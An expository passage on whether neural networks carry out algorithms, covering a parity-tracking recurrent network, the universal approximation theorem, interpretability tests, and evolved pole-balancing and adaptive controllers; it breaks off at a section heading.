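# Do Neural Networks Compute Algorithms? Evidence from Trained and Evolved Networks

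## How fixed weights can carry out a procedure

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The result becomes an input to other units. A training process, rather than an engineer, normally sets the weights, usually starting from random values, and they stay fixed once training ends. Since nobody writes a procedure into the network, it is an open question whether a given network carries one out. A network that adds two numbers, for example, might use something like column addition or might only store many sums. The difference matters because a network with a general method should keep working on inputs unlike its training examples, where a network that only stores answers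 should fail.

### Weights, activations and state

Weights, which here include biases, are the numbers that training fixes. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for each input. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. They stress that a researcher can record every weight and activation, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity.

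A feedforward network passes numbers once through a series of layers, from input to output. This is called a forward pass. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next time step. The activations it carries over are its state.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each position. Every layer has an attention module, through which positions collect information from one another, and a small feedforward block (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write layer k as a sum:

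h(k) = h(k−1) + attention(h(k−1)) + MLP(h′(k))

Here h(k−1) is the layer's input, and h′(k) is that input plus the attention output. Each layer adds to what earlier layers computed, so later layers can still use it. Despite their name, the "attention weights", which determine how much one position takes from another, are activations that the transformer computes anew for every input. So even the routing of information inside a transformer varies with the input, while its weights stay fixed.

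Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeats one small correction many times:

θ(n+1) = θ(n) − η∇L(θ(n))

L measures the error on the training data, ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Neuroevolution instead generates many candidate networks, scores each on the task, and makes the next generation by randomly varying the best ones. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can tune units whose output jumps between 0 and 1. The gradient for such units is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Both methods are guided only by a score, and neither contains a description of how to do the task.

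### A function, a table and an algorithm

One example is the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The function is just the pairing of strings with answers, such as 1011 with "odd" and 1001 with "even". A table stores that pairing with one row for each string. It needs 16 rows for four-bit strings, 1,024 for ten-bit strings, and more than 10^30 for hundred-bit strings, so no table can cover strings of every length.

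An algorithm produces its answer through intermediate results. To determine whether a binary string contains an even number of 1s, one algorithm reads the string from left to right and keeps a single bit, which it flips at every 1. Another counts all the 1s and then checks whether the total is even. Both compute the same function, but their intermediate results have little in common.

Correct answers on ten-bit strings alone cannot show which of these produced them. A heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer only for some range of inputs, could also have done so. For example, a counter that sticks at five would be correct on every string with up to five ones and wrong on strings with six.

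A network therefore implements an algorithm only if its internal states, and the causal relations between them, correspond to the algorithm's steps. Correct answers alone don't establish this. Philosophers disagree about how strict the correspondence must be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats implementation as a causal claim, supported by evidence from interventions on the lower-level system.

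### Why frozen weights do not freeze behaviour

Frozen weights can look like a reason to rule algorithms out. If nothing in the network changes after training, it seems to hold no more than a fixed set of responses. But the wiring of a computer's processor does not change either while it runs a program. What changes is the contents of its registers and memory, and the same circuit does different things to the same input depending on those contents. A recurrent network has the same arrangement:

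h(t+1) = f(W, h(t), x(t))

W stands for the weights, x(t) for the input at time t, and h(t) for the state at time t. W is the same at every step, but each state depends on the one before it, so an early input can affect the response to a much later one. A network has no separate store for a program, so its weights must serve as both wiring and program. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports a similar comparison by the researcher Chris Olah, who likened studying a network's insides to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. In this comparison, the activations correspond to the program's variables.

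A single forward pass through a feedforward network or a transformer has layers instead of time steps, and each layer's activations are intermediate results for the next. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps one pass can perform, and therefore which procedures it can carry out. When a transformer generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, which loosens this restriction somewhat.

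This shows that fixed weights can carry out a procedure, but it gives no reason to expect that training will find one. A network that used its state only to encode the string received so far, then read off a memorised answer, would also satisfy the equation above.

### The odd-ones network

Three units are enough to carry out the flipping-bit algorithm. They are threshold units: step(z) is 1 when z is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Let s be the stored state, which starts at 0, and x the incoming bit. At each time step the network computes

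u = step(s + x − 0.5)

v = step(s + x − 1.5)

new s = step(u − v − 0.5)

The unit u comes out as 1 when at least one of s and x is 1, and v comes out as 1 only when both are. The new state is 1 when u is 1 and v is 0, in other words when exactly one of s and x is 1. An incoming 0 therefore leaves the state alone, and an incoming 1 flips it. A state of 1 means "odd so far". On the string 1011 the run goes like this:

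| Time step | s before | x | u | v | new s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is correct for a string with three ones. The input and the weights are the same at steps 1 and 3, but the input of 1 raises the state at step 1 and lowers it at step 3 because the network was in a different state beforehand.

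The three formulas don't depend on the length of the string. Before any bit arrives, s is 0, which is correct because zero is an even number of ones. If s is correct at some point, it stays correct after the next bit, because a 0 leaves it unchanged and a 1 flips it. So six weights and three biases are enough to track whether the number of ones is even or odd in a string of any length.

A person picked those nine numbers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) examines whether gradient descent arrives at anything equivalent, using recurrent networks on the same task. One network had 100 recurrent units and was trained on all bit strings up to length 10. Van Rossem and Saxe recorded its vector of activations after every string and noted which vector followed when the next bit was a 0 or a 1. They counted two strings that led to the same vector as one state,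 because the network must respond identically to any further input after either string. The result is a map of states and transitions, which is a finite automaton if the number of states is finite.

Early in training the map had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for each training string, which makes it a table. Around the moment when the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. Error on long strings then dropped for all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe found that all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output, so merging removed only distinctions the task does not need. The finished automaton still had many more than two states, but a standard reduction procedure collapsed it into exactly the two-state machine of the worked example. In their tests, a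 network trained on short strings stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

They explain the mergers by continuity. If two strings call for the same answer and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other's activations closer to those of the first reduces the error. The network's ability to handle long strings is a by-product of reducing this error, since gradient descent does not optimize for it directly.

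Training does not always turn the tree into an algorithm. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights. Every run fitted its training data, but with too few examples or too large initial weights the network kept its tree, and its accuracy on strings of 100 bits stayed at chance, 0.5. With enough examples and small enough weights, accuracy jumped to 1.0, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. The same design could therefore fit its training data as either a table or an algorithm. These networks were tiny and the task was artificial, though randomly generated automata gave similar results. The findings apply less neatly to transformers. In one trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw merging in the attention pattern but not in the hidden activations.

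### The universal approximation theorem

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved an often-cited theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*. It states that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate practically any function from one finite-dimensional space to another as closely as one likes, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available". George Cybenko published a version for continuous functions in the same year. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K and any margin of error ε > 0, some network φ satisfies |f(x) − φ(x)| < ε for every x in K. Hornik (1991) later showed that the result holds for any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function.

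The proof idea behind the universal approximation theorem suggests that the theorem does not show that networks can run any algorithm, because the network it constructs is essentially a look-up table. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sketches the construction. Subtracting one step function from another gives a bump: step(x − a) − step(x − b) is 1 between a and b and 0 elsewhere. An output weight scales each bump to the height of the target function at that spot, and enough bumps side by side trace out the whole curve. Each bump is an entry in the table, and its output weight is the stored value. The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, and the range of each cut into ten intervals, a tiling of this kind has ten billion cells.

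The theorem concerns input-output behaviour, which a table can match as well as an algorithm can. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, but this does not show that they carry out procedures such as search. The theorem also applies only within K, a bounded region with a fixed number of inputs. It does not constrain the network outside K, where a table and an algorithm would differ. The theorem does not cover the odd-ones task, because its strings can be any length.

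Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes approximation theory as an account of what networks can represent before training is considered. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) notes that approximation theorems leave open how many neurons a given accuracy requires, whether gradient descent will find the right weights, and whether a network trained on finite data will generalise. For some families of functions, a shallow network may need exponentially many neurons where a deeper one needs only a modest number, according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026).

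*Inner Alignment*, a beginners' post on the discussion forum LessWrong about whether an AI system optimises the objective its designers specify, originally argued that since neural networks are universal function approximators, some of them will implement search algorithms. A commenter objected that a large enough look-up table can also approximate any function, without searching for anything. The post's author agreed that the proof they knew relied on brute force, using very large networks, and so was no evidence that any weights implement algorithms. The author rewrote the passage to claim only that some sets of weights implement search algorithms, and asked readers for better evidence.

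The commenter went further and suggested that a feedforward network with frozen weights is not importantly different from a look-up table, though recurrence might make a difference. This is harder to accept, because whether a feedforward network is a look-up table depends on what happens between its layers, and one has to look inside to find out.

### Four tests

Researchers can examine the inside of a network in several ways, and the evidence from any particular network is only as good as the tests used. Four of these tests matter for the cases that follow.

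The easiest test is to check whether the behaviour holds outside the training range, which for the odd-ones task means on longer strings. A lookup table has no entries for these strings, so a network that still answers correctly must be doing something other than looking up answers. Heuristics are harder to rule out this way, because a rule of limited range can keep working well beyond the training data before it fails. Passing the test also doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because flipping a bit at each one and counting all the ones would both pass.

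If a network follows an algorithm, researchers should also be able to read the algorithm's intermediate results from its activations. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some quantity from the activations. The three-unit network needs no probe, because s is the running answer. In a network of 100 units, the same information may be spread over many units, and the probe has to learn the right combination. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a probe's success. The network may not use the information, and a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself rather than find it. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real quantity means little.

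To show that the network uses an intermediate result, researchers must change that result and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In ablation, a crude version of this test, they switch off part of a network to see what stops working. If v is held at 0 in the odd-ones network, the new state equals u, so the output indicates only whether the input has contained any ones so far. The network then outputs "odd" for 11, which is wrong, and for 1011, which is right, so testing only 1011 would miss the damage. Ablation can also mislead in large networks, where a second pathway may carry the same information and keep the output intact after the first is removed.

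A causal intervention is more specific. The researcher sets an internal activation to a chosen value and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would produce from that value. In the run on 1011, the state after two bits is 1. If the researcher overwrites it with 0 and leaves the last two bits unchanged, the state goes to 1 and then to 0, and the answer changes to "even", as it should if s is the running answer. In larger networks, researchers often take the replacement value from a run on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention.

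This is strong evidence, but it depends on how the researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables before intervening. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. In its experiments, even untrained networks with random weights produced near-perfect scores. Restricting the mapping to a simple form, such as a linear one, avoids the problem, but the researcher then needs some reason to believe that the network encodes the variables in that form.

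The most demanding test is to explain, from the weights, how each intermediate result produces the next. For the odd-ones network, this explanation took a few lines, and it allowed the claim about strings of any length to be proved rather than extrapolated from samples. Large networks can seldom be explained this way, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. They test whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit can produce it alone. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle the unusual cases.

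## Evolved networks that balance an inverted pendulum

Some evolved controllers have so few weights that one can write down everything they compute, which makes them a good first case for these tests. Researchers have evolved many such controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. A single neuron with four weights can solve the easiest version of this old benchmark.

### The cart and the pole

A cart on a short, straight track carries a pole hinged at its foot. The pole is an inverted pendulum, so it falls over unless a controller keeps moving the hinge back underneath it by pushing the cart left or right. Engineers call the system being controlled the "plant", which here consists of the cart, the pole and the track.

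Four numbers describe the cart and pole at any moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from vertical and angular velocity. *The Pole Balancing Problem* (Brownlee, 2005) gives the usual settings. The cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 m long, and the track extends 2.4 m either side of its centre. Every 0.02 seconds, the controller receives the four numbers and returns a force. It fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart runs off the track.

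Researchers normally simulate the task on a computer, and the details vary. In Brownlee's version, the controller always pushes at full strength, either left or right. In *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) allowed any force up to 10 newtons except those very close to zero, so that no network could succeed by leaving a perfectly upright pole alone. They counted the task as solved when a network lasted 100,000 steps, a little over half an hour of simulated time.

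### A controller with two weights

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the pole is 1 m long and has all its mass at the top. For small angles, measured in radians, it obeys

angle″ = 9.8 × angle − a

Here angle″ is the acceleration of the angle, a is the acceleration of the cart, and rightward is positive. Gravity contributes 9.8 × angle, so the further the pole leans, the faster its fall accelerates. The cart contributes −a, because accelerating towards the side on which the pole leans moves the hinge back under the mass. If the cart stands still, a pole that starts at 4° passes the 12° limit in just over half a second.

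An obvious remedy is to accelerate the cart in proportion to the lean. With a = 20 × angle, the equation becomes

angle″ = −10.2 × angle

The pole now accelerates back towards upright, but the same equation describes a frictionless swing. The pole is still moving when it reaches upright, so it passes through and leans the other way. It swings 4° to each side forever, and each full swing takes about two seconds.

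Adding the angular velocity, written angle′, cures this. With a = 20 × angle + 6 × angle′,

angle″ = −10.2 × angle − 6 × angle′

The new term always opposes the pole's motion, as friction would. A pole that starts at rest at 4° leans 2.0° after half a second, 0.6° after one second and 0.02° after two.

One neuron with the weights 20 and 6 computes this acceleration. In each cycle of the control loop, the cart moves, the pole responds, the sensors deliver a new angle and angular velocity, and the neuron computes again. The weights don't have to be exact. For a real pole, whose mass is spread along its length, the equations that Gomez and colleagues used give an angular acceleration of 14.7 × angle − 1.5 × a, and the same two weights still bring the pole upright.

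These two weights balance the pole but do not solve the whole task, because the neuron has no information about where the cart is. After correcting the 4° lean, the cart is still rolling at about 0.4 metres per second, and it reaches the end of the track after roughly six seconds. Two more weights fix this:

a = 30 × angle + 10 × angle′ + 1 × position + 2 × cart velocity

The sign of the position term is counterintuitive because it makes the controller first accelerate the cart further right when the cart is already to the right of the centre. This tips the pole to the left, and the two angle terms then drive the cart left to catch it, which takes the cart back towards the centre. The controller computes only four multiplications and a sum. It contains no planned sequence of a preparatory move and a follow-up, though an observer might think it does.

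Brownlee describes the same kind of controller, a single neuron with four inputs, as a known solution to the one-pole task. He adds that a random search easily finds suitable weights and that the controller fails when the cart is too far from the centre.

### When the velocities are hidden

The task becomes harder if the controller receives only the position and the angle. Suppose the pole leans 4.0° to the right. If it leaned 3.9° one step earlier, it is falling at 5° per second, and the two-weight controller would accelerate the cart at 1.9 m/s². If it leaned 4.1° one step earlier, it is swinging back toward upright, and the controller would accelerate the cart at only 0.9 m/s². The current angle is the same in both cases, so a feedforward network that receives only current readings must output the same acceleration.

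To tell them apart, a network can keep the last angle and take a difference. With readings 0.02 seconds apart, the angular velocity is about 50 × (angle − previous angle). Putting this into the two-weight controller gives

a = 320 × angle − 300 × previous angle

A recurrent network can do this with one extra unit that copies the current angle and passes it on at the next step. The stored angle is an intermediate result, and it passes the causal test from the previous section. Overwriting a stored 3.9° with 4.1° lowers the acceleration from 1.9 to 0.9 m/s², as it should if the unit holds the earlier angle.

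Igel (2003) points out in *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies* that such a controller must be able to use history, and that recurrent networks can. The memory can also be outside the network. Gomez and colleagues gave some of their feedforward learners the previous position, angle and force as extra inputs.

### Pasemann's small networks

In *Evolving Neurocontrollers for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum* (1997), Pasemann evolved the network's size and wiring as well as its weights. His program altered weights and biases, and randomly added and removed neurons and connections. The score was higher for an upright pole and a centred cart, and lower for each neuron and connection. Networks often grew large in the middle of a run, and smaller ones that worked equally well appeared later.

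When the networks received all four measurements, this process found the smallest possible solution, a single output neuron with four weights. This is the four-weight controller described above, except that its tanh activation function limits the force. It balanced the pole without oscillation, brought the cart to the centre, and worked from starting positions far outside the range used during evolution.

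When Pasemann removed the two velocities, every successful network was recurrent. Each contained either a neuron with a negative connection to itself or a loop with one negative connection. The simplest was again a single neuron:

output = tanh(w₁ × position + w₂ × angle − c × previous output)

The previous output depended largely on the previous angle, so subtracting a fraction of that output is somewhat like taking the difference between two angles. This network kept the pole up from a wide range of starting states, but the cart kept oscillating around the centre and never came to rest.

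A larger network did settle, and Pasemann argued that it consisted of two cooperating parts, one for balancing and one for centring. To check this, he evolved separate networks only to centre the cart. One of them had the same structure as the supposed centring part but different weights. This similarity supports his interpretation only indirectly, because he did not disable the centring part to see whether only centring would fail.

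Other networks worked in stranger ways. One brought the cart and pole close to their targets, then produced erratic pushes that still kept the pole from falling. Another used chaotic internal dynamics to stabilise the system. Others relied on internal oscillators, units that switch back and forth, which kept the cart shaking.

However, a network can contain a conspicuous mechanism that it doesn't need to perform well. One controller had a neuron whose negative self-connection made it a switchable oscillator, which seemed central to how the controller worked. When Pasemann weakened the connection to just below the strength needed for oscillation, the controller did equally well on the benchmark. He reports that the same kind of change can drastically reduce performance in other networks.

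### NEAT

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen studied a harder version with two poles, 1 m and 0.1 m long, side by side on the same cart. A single force can control both because poles of different lengths respond differently to the same push. In the hardest setting, the network receives the cart's position and the poles' angles but no velocities.

A controller can cheat on this task by shaking the cart so quickly that the poles never fall far, without tracking velocities at all. To discourage this, Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), used a score that Gruau and colleagues had introduced in 1996:

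score = 0.1 × (t / 1000) + 0.9 × (0.75 / S)

Here t is the number of steps, out of 1,000, for which the poles stay up. S is the sum of the absolute values of the cart's position and velocity and the long pole's angle and angular velocity over the last 100 steps. Shaking makes S large, so a network must keep the cart steady to get a high score. A network that lasts fewer than 100 steps scores zero on the second term.

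Their method, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), works as follows:

1. It starts with a population of 1,000 networks that have no hidden units. Every input connects directly to the output, with random weights.
2. It runs each network on the task and computes its score.
3. It groups similar networks into species and divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species.
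4. It gives each species a number of offspring in proportion to its total adjusted score, removes the weakest members and breeds from the rest.
5. It mutates the offspring. Most mutations change weights, some add a connection, and a few add a unit in the middle of an existing connection. It then returns to step 2.

Breeding two networks with different wiring is difficult because the program has to identify which connections correspond. NEAT gives every new connection a serial number when it first appears, and descendants inherit the number. When two networks breed, NEAT matches connections that have the same number, and the offspring inherits each of these from one parent at random. When only one parent has a connection, the offspring inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

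The serial numbers also measure how different two networks are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of connections in one network that are newer than any in the other, and D is the number of remaining connections that only one of the two networks has. N is the number of connections in the larger network, W is the average weight difference among the shared connections, and the three constants set the importance of each term. A network belongs to a species if its δ from a representative member is below a threshold.

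Species matter because a new unit usually lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted its weights. If such a network competed with the whole population, it would die out before its weights improved. Within a species it competes mainly with similar networks, which gives it a few generations to improve.

As a basic check, Stanley and Miikkulainen had NEAT evolve a network for exclusive-or, the same function that the odd-ones network applies to its state and each new bit. All 100 runs succeeded, after trying 4,755 networks on average. To balance two poles without velocity inputs, NEAT had to try an average of 33,184 networks over 20 runs. Enforced SubPopulations, which evolved weights for a fixed type of wiring, needed 169,466, and Gruau's own method needed 840,000.

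To count as a solution, a network had to balance both poles for 100,000 steps from one starting state, and then for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starting states. The networks that NEAT found succeeded from 286 of them on average. So a network that balances the poles for half an hour from one start can fail within 20 seconds from more than half of the others. Some of those starts may be impossible for any controller, since they include a fast-moving cart near the end of the track. Even so, the long run from a single start clearly makes the controllers look more general than they are.

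Stanley and Miikkulainen describe one evolved network that is small enough to explain. Its single hidden unit, which has a connection to itself, tracks how the difference between the two pole angles is changing, and so whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other. The network controls the cart without computing the velocity of each pole separately. An engineer who assumed that any solution must reconstruct all the missing velocities would have looked for intermediate results that this network does not compute.

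Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time, using the easier two-pole task in which the network receives velocities. Full NEAT needed 3,600 networks to solve it. NEAT needed 5,557 without breeding between networks, 23,033 when it began from random wiring, and 25,600 without species. When the networks had a fixed layer of ten hidden units and could not grow, 80 per cent of runs failed. Because these ablations changed the search method, they explain how NEAT finds controllers but not how the controllers work. Solutions to this task had between zero and four hidden units, so one layer of weights was sometimes enough to balance two poles.

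### Evolution against gradient-based learning

Gomez and colleagues compared a wide range of methods on four versions of the task. Their own method, CoSyNE, keeps a separate pool of candidate values for each weight and assembles networks from these pools. Their baseline was random guessing, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one works. The table gives the average number of balancing attempts each method needed.

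| Method | One pole, all measurements | One pole, no velocities | Two poles, all measurements | Two poles, no velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 199 | 8,557 | 474,329 | 415,209 |
| Q-learning with a network | 2,056 | 11,331 | 10,582 | no progress |
| Recurrent policy gradients | 863* | 1,893* | 4,981* | 5,649* |
| NEAT | 743 | 1,523 | 3,600 | 6,929† |
| CoSyNE | 98 | 127 | 954 | 1,249 |

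\* Success meant 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. † With the score that penalises shaking.

NEAT's figure for the hardest task is much lower than the 2002 figure of 33,184, partly because it comes from later work that used populations of 16 networks instead of 1,000. Such comparisons depend heavily on settings like population size. Gomez and colleagues ran some methods themselves and took other results from published papers.

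The recurrent policy gradient method trains its controller by gradient descent, using many attempts to estimate how the expected reward depends on each weight. The controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network with units designed to hold information over many steps. The method made substantial progress in balancing two poles without velocity inputs, though a run had to last only a little over three minutes of simulated time. Gradient-based training can therefore find controllers of this kind too.

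In Q-learning, the network receives the state of the plant and a possible force, and estimates how well applying that force would turn out in the long run. A program outside the network gets these estimates for 26 forces and usually picks the force with the best one. The system does compare alternatives, but an engineer wrote the comparison into that program, and the trained weights don't perform it.

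The evolutionary methods were generally more efficient than the others on these tasks, but only two of them, CoSyNE and CMA-ES, stood out on the hardest one. The comparison dates from 2008, so it is weak evidence about current reinforcement learning. Its most useful result here is the random baseline, which shows that about one random set of weights in 200 balances a single pole for half an hour when all measurements are available. Gomez and colleagues hoped this result would end the use of the one-pole task for evaluating learning systems.

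On two poles without velocities, every method with results for both scores needed more attempts under the score that penalises shaking than under the plain endurance test. CoSyNE's average rose from 1,249 to 3,416, and random guessing went from 415,209 to 1,232,296. One likely reason is that some networks pass the endurance test by shaking the cart. But the stricter score also requires the cart to be steadier, so excluding those networks may not account for the whole increase.

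### Weight-agnostic networks

The weights matter a great deal in all these experiments. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) studied how much of a solution can come from the wiring instead. Their search resembled NEAT but never tuned individual weights. It gave every connection the same weight and tested each network with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. Networks with a good average score and few connections were more likely to survive. Mutations could add units and connections or change a unit's activation function.

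In a harder version of the cart-pole task, the pole starts out hanging down, and the controller must swing it up before balancing it. No linear controller can do this, so the four-weight neuron is not enough. The best evolved network, which had 52 connections, was compared with an ordinary network that had one hidden layer of ten units, and the scores are averages over 100 trials.

| Weights | Evolved wiring | Ordinary wiring |
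|---|---|---|
| A different random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value shared by all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best shared value | 723 | 8 |
| Individually tuned values | 932 | 918 |

With the best shared weight, the evolved network balanced the pole after a few swings, while the ordinary network did almost nothing. Much of the solution must therefore be in the wiring and the choice of activation functions. But the weights still matter, since scores collapsed when each connection had its own random weight. Gaier and Ha attribute this mainly to inconsistent signs. It also mattered that the search tested a range of shared weights. When it used a single value such as 0.7, the resulting network failed completely at 0.6.

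The wiring diagram of an evolved network shows how it swings the pole up. One unit receives the pole's angular velocity and responds most strongly when that velocity is zero, so it pushes the cart when the pole hangs still. As the cart nears the end of the track, connections from the cart's position input push it back. The cart slows and the pole swings. The pole's motion then weakens the original push, the cart snaps back towards the centre, and the pole swings up. If the pole falls, the cycle starts again. The network needs no stored sequence of stages, because each push changes the measurements that determine the next push.

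The network worked without weight training, but finding it took a search of 1,024 generations with 192 networks in each. During that search, selection stored in the wiring what training would normally store in the weights.

### Evolution and large networks

Nearly all large networks are now trained by gradient descent, but evolution is still useful where gradients are missing or unhelpful, as with threshold units. Gaier and Ha evolved networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tuned their individual weights. Methods that use only a network's score found better weights than gradient descent did. Gaier and Ha suspect that the networks' unusual mixture of activation functions makes the error hard for gradient descent to reduce.

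Evolution strategies extend the idea to much larger networks. They add random changes to all the weights at once, score each altered copy, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of weights this way, and reported that it could outperform standard reinforcement learning. Gradient descent had already trained those models, so the result doesn't yet show that evolution can train large networks from scratch.

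### From a control loop to an algorithm

A network that balances a pole must be responding to its measurements. A fixed sequence of pushes could not keep the pole upright, because in the simple pole equation any small error grows more than twentyfold every second. So even the smallest of these controllers forms a feedback loop with the pole.

A lookup table can also close such a loop. Brownlee describes BOXES, a pole-balancing system that Michie and Chambers built in the 1960s. It divided the possible states of the cart and pole into regions, stored a push for each region and revised the pushes with experience. Each correction was a lookup, so a network's success at balancing does not rule out that it also works as a table.

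The single-neuron controller implements a formula, a weighted sum with no intermediate steps beyond the products. The repetition comes from the pendulum and from the clock that runs the neuron every 0.02 seconds. If there is an algorithm here, the network performs only one line of it. The dispute over the steam-engine governor is about whether this kind of feedback loop counts as computation at all.

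The small controllers are therefore weak evidence that networks can learn richer procedures such as search. A search has to generate alternatives, evaluate them and keep track of the best so far, and a weighted sum does none of this. Because one random set of weights in 200 can do the task, success at it does not suggest that training can find a procedure with many coordinated parts. A controller that represents no future states can also produce behaviour that looks planned, such as first moving the cart away from the centre.

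Networks without velocity inputs provide better evidence because they have to retain information from one step to the next. Random guessing needed about 43 times as many attempts to find a one-pole controller of this kind. In the worked example, the stored angle has a definite role, and changing it changes the push predictably. Pasemann's networks and the one-hidden-unit solution from NEAT also show that evolution can find internal quantities an engineer would not have chosen.

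However, this memory is very short, and the cart and poles never change, so evolution could fit the weights to that one system. If the masses and lengths varied from run to run, the network would also have to estimate them from the system's responses.

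## Controllers that adapt to a new machine without changing their weights

When a machine's mass or motor strength is unknown, engineers usually use adaptive control, in which a hand-written rule adjusts the controller's parameters while it runs. A recurrent network can adapt to such a machine with its weights frozen, because its state can hold an estimate of properties the machine's sensors do not measure.

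### Adaptation through state

Suppose a controller has to bring a vehicle to rest, and at each time step

next velocity = velocity + b × command

Here b is how strongly the vehicle responds to a command. If the controller had the right value of b, the command −velocity / b would stop the vehicle in one step. Without that value, a fixed rule such as command = −velocity works for some vehicles and fails for others. Starting at 4 m/s, a vehicle with b = 0.5 slows to 2, then 1, then 0.5 m/s. A vehicle with b = 2 goes to −4 m/s, then back to 4, and keeps alternating between the two.

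The vehicle's first response is enough to work out b. Suppose the controller starts with the guess b = 1 and issues the command −4. If the velocity drops from 4 to 2, dividing the change of −2 by the command of −4 gives b = 0.5, and the next command of −4 stops the vehicle. If the velocity instead drops to −2, the change is −6, so b = 1.5 and a command of 1.33 stops the vehicle.

Suppose a gust later pushes both vehicles to 3 m/s. The controller issues −6 to the first vehicle and −2 to the second because its stored estimates for them differ, even though the measurement is the same.

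Real measurements are noisy, so a good controller would average many responses instead of relying on one. A recurrent network can do this by combining its old estimate with new evidence at every time step. It also has to divide by the estimate. A weighted sum cannot do this, so the network needs nonlinear units to approximate the division.

A conventional adaptive controller might use command = −K × velocity, with a separate rule that updates K after each response. The network could do the same arithmetic, but an engineer writes the conventional controller's update rule, whereas training has to find the network's rule and encode it in the weights. Resetting the network's state erases what it has inferred about the current vehicle but leaves its method of inference intact.

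### One controller for three systems

Feldkamp and Puskorius (1997) reported an early example from the Ford Research Laboratory in *Fixed-Weight Controller for Multiple Systems*. They trained one recurrent network to stabilise three simulated systems, and gave it no input that identified which system it was controlling.

Each system has three variables, which change at every time step depending on their current values and three control signals. Without control, the first system settles at one of several resting points, the second moves in cycles that never quite repeat, and the third is chaotic. The controller received the three variables and had to bring them all to zero. The systems' equations have the same form and differ only in their constants, although Feldkamp and Puskorius call the systems unrelated.

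The controller had two recurrent layers, of eight and six units, and three outputs. Training worked as follows:

1. A copy of the controller ran on each system, with random starting values for both the system and the controller's state.
2. Every 30 to 50 steps, the program moved the system to new random values but left the controller's state alone.
3. The program calculated how each weight affected the errors on all the systems, tracing effects back through up to 20 time steps.
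4. It then changed the weights in every copy in the same way, to reduce all the errors together.

When Feldkamp and Puskorius left out the random starting values for the controller's state, they could find combinations of starting values from which the chaotic system never settled.

In Feldkamp and Puskorius's first experiment, zero control was enough to hold any of the systems at zero. In the second, they added a constant push to each system, so each needed different control signals to stay there. Once a system has settled, its recent measurements are all close to zero, whichever system it is. A feedforward network that receives only those measurements would have to give nearly the same output for all three. They therefore suggest that such a network could not do the task, and that the controller has to identify the system partly from its own state. This argument is not conclusive, because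 the variables settled near zero rather than exactly at it, and the small remaining values could help identify the system. They didn't examine the controller's activations to see how its state differed between systems.

The controller recovered when Feldkamp and Puskorius switched systems mid-run without resetting anything. They also restarted each system from a million random states. In the noise-free systems of the second experiment, no variable exceeded 0.13 once 100 steps had passed after a restart. With noise, a variable occasionally rose above 0.75 and quickly returned, about once every 12,500 steps in the chaotic system. A controller trained without noise did very poorly on noisy systems. Feldkamp and Puskorius note that extensive tests like these do not prove that the controller is stable.

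They expected it to work only on the three training systems and modest variations of them. It may therefore just recognise which system it is connected to and switch to a response stored during training. That is more limited than estimating b for a vehicle not seen in training.

### Evolved circuits that learn

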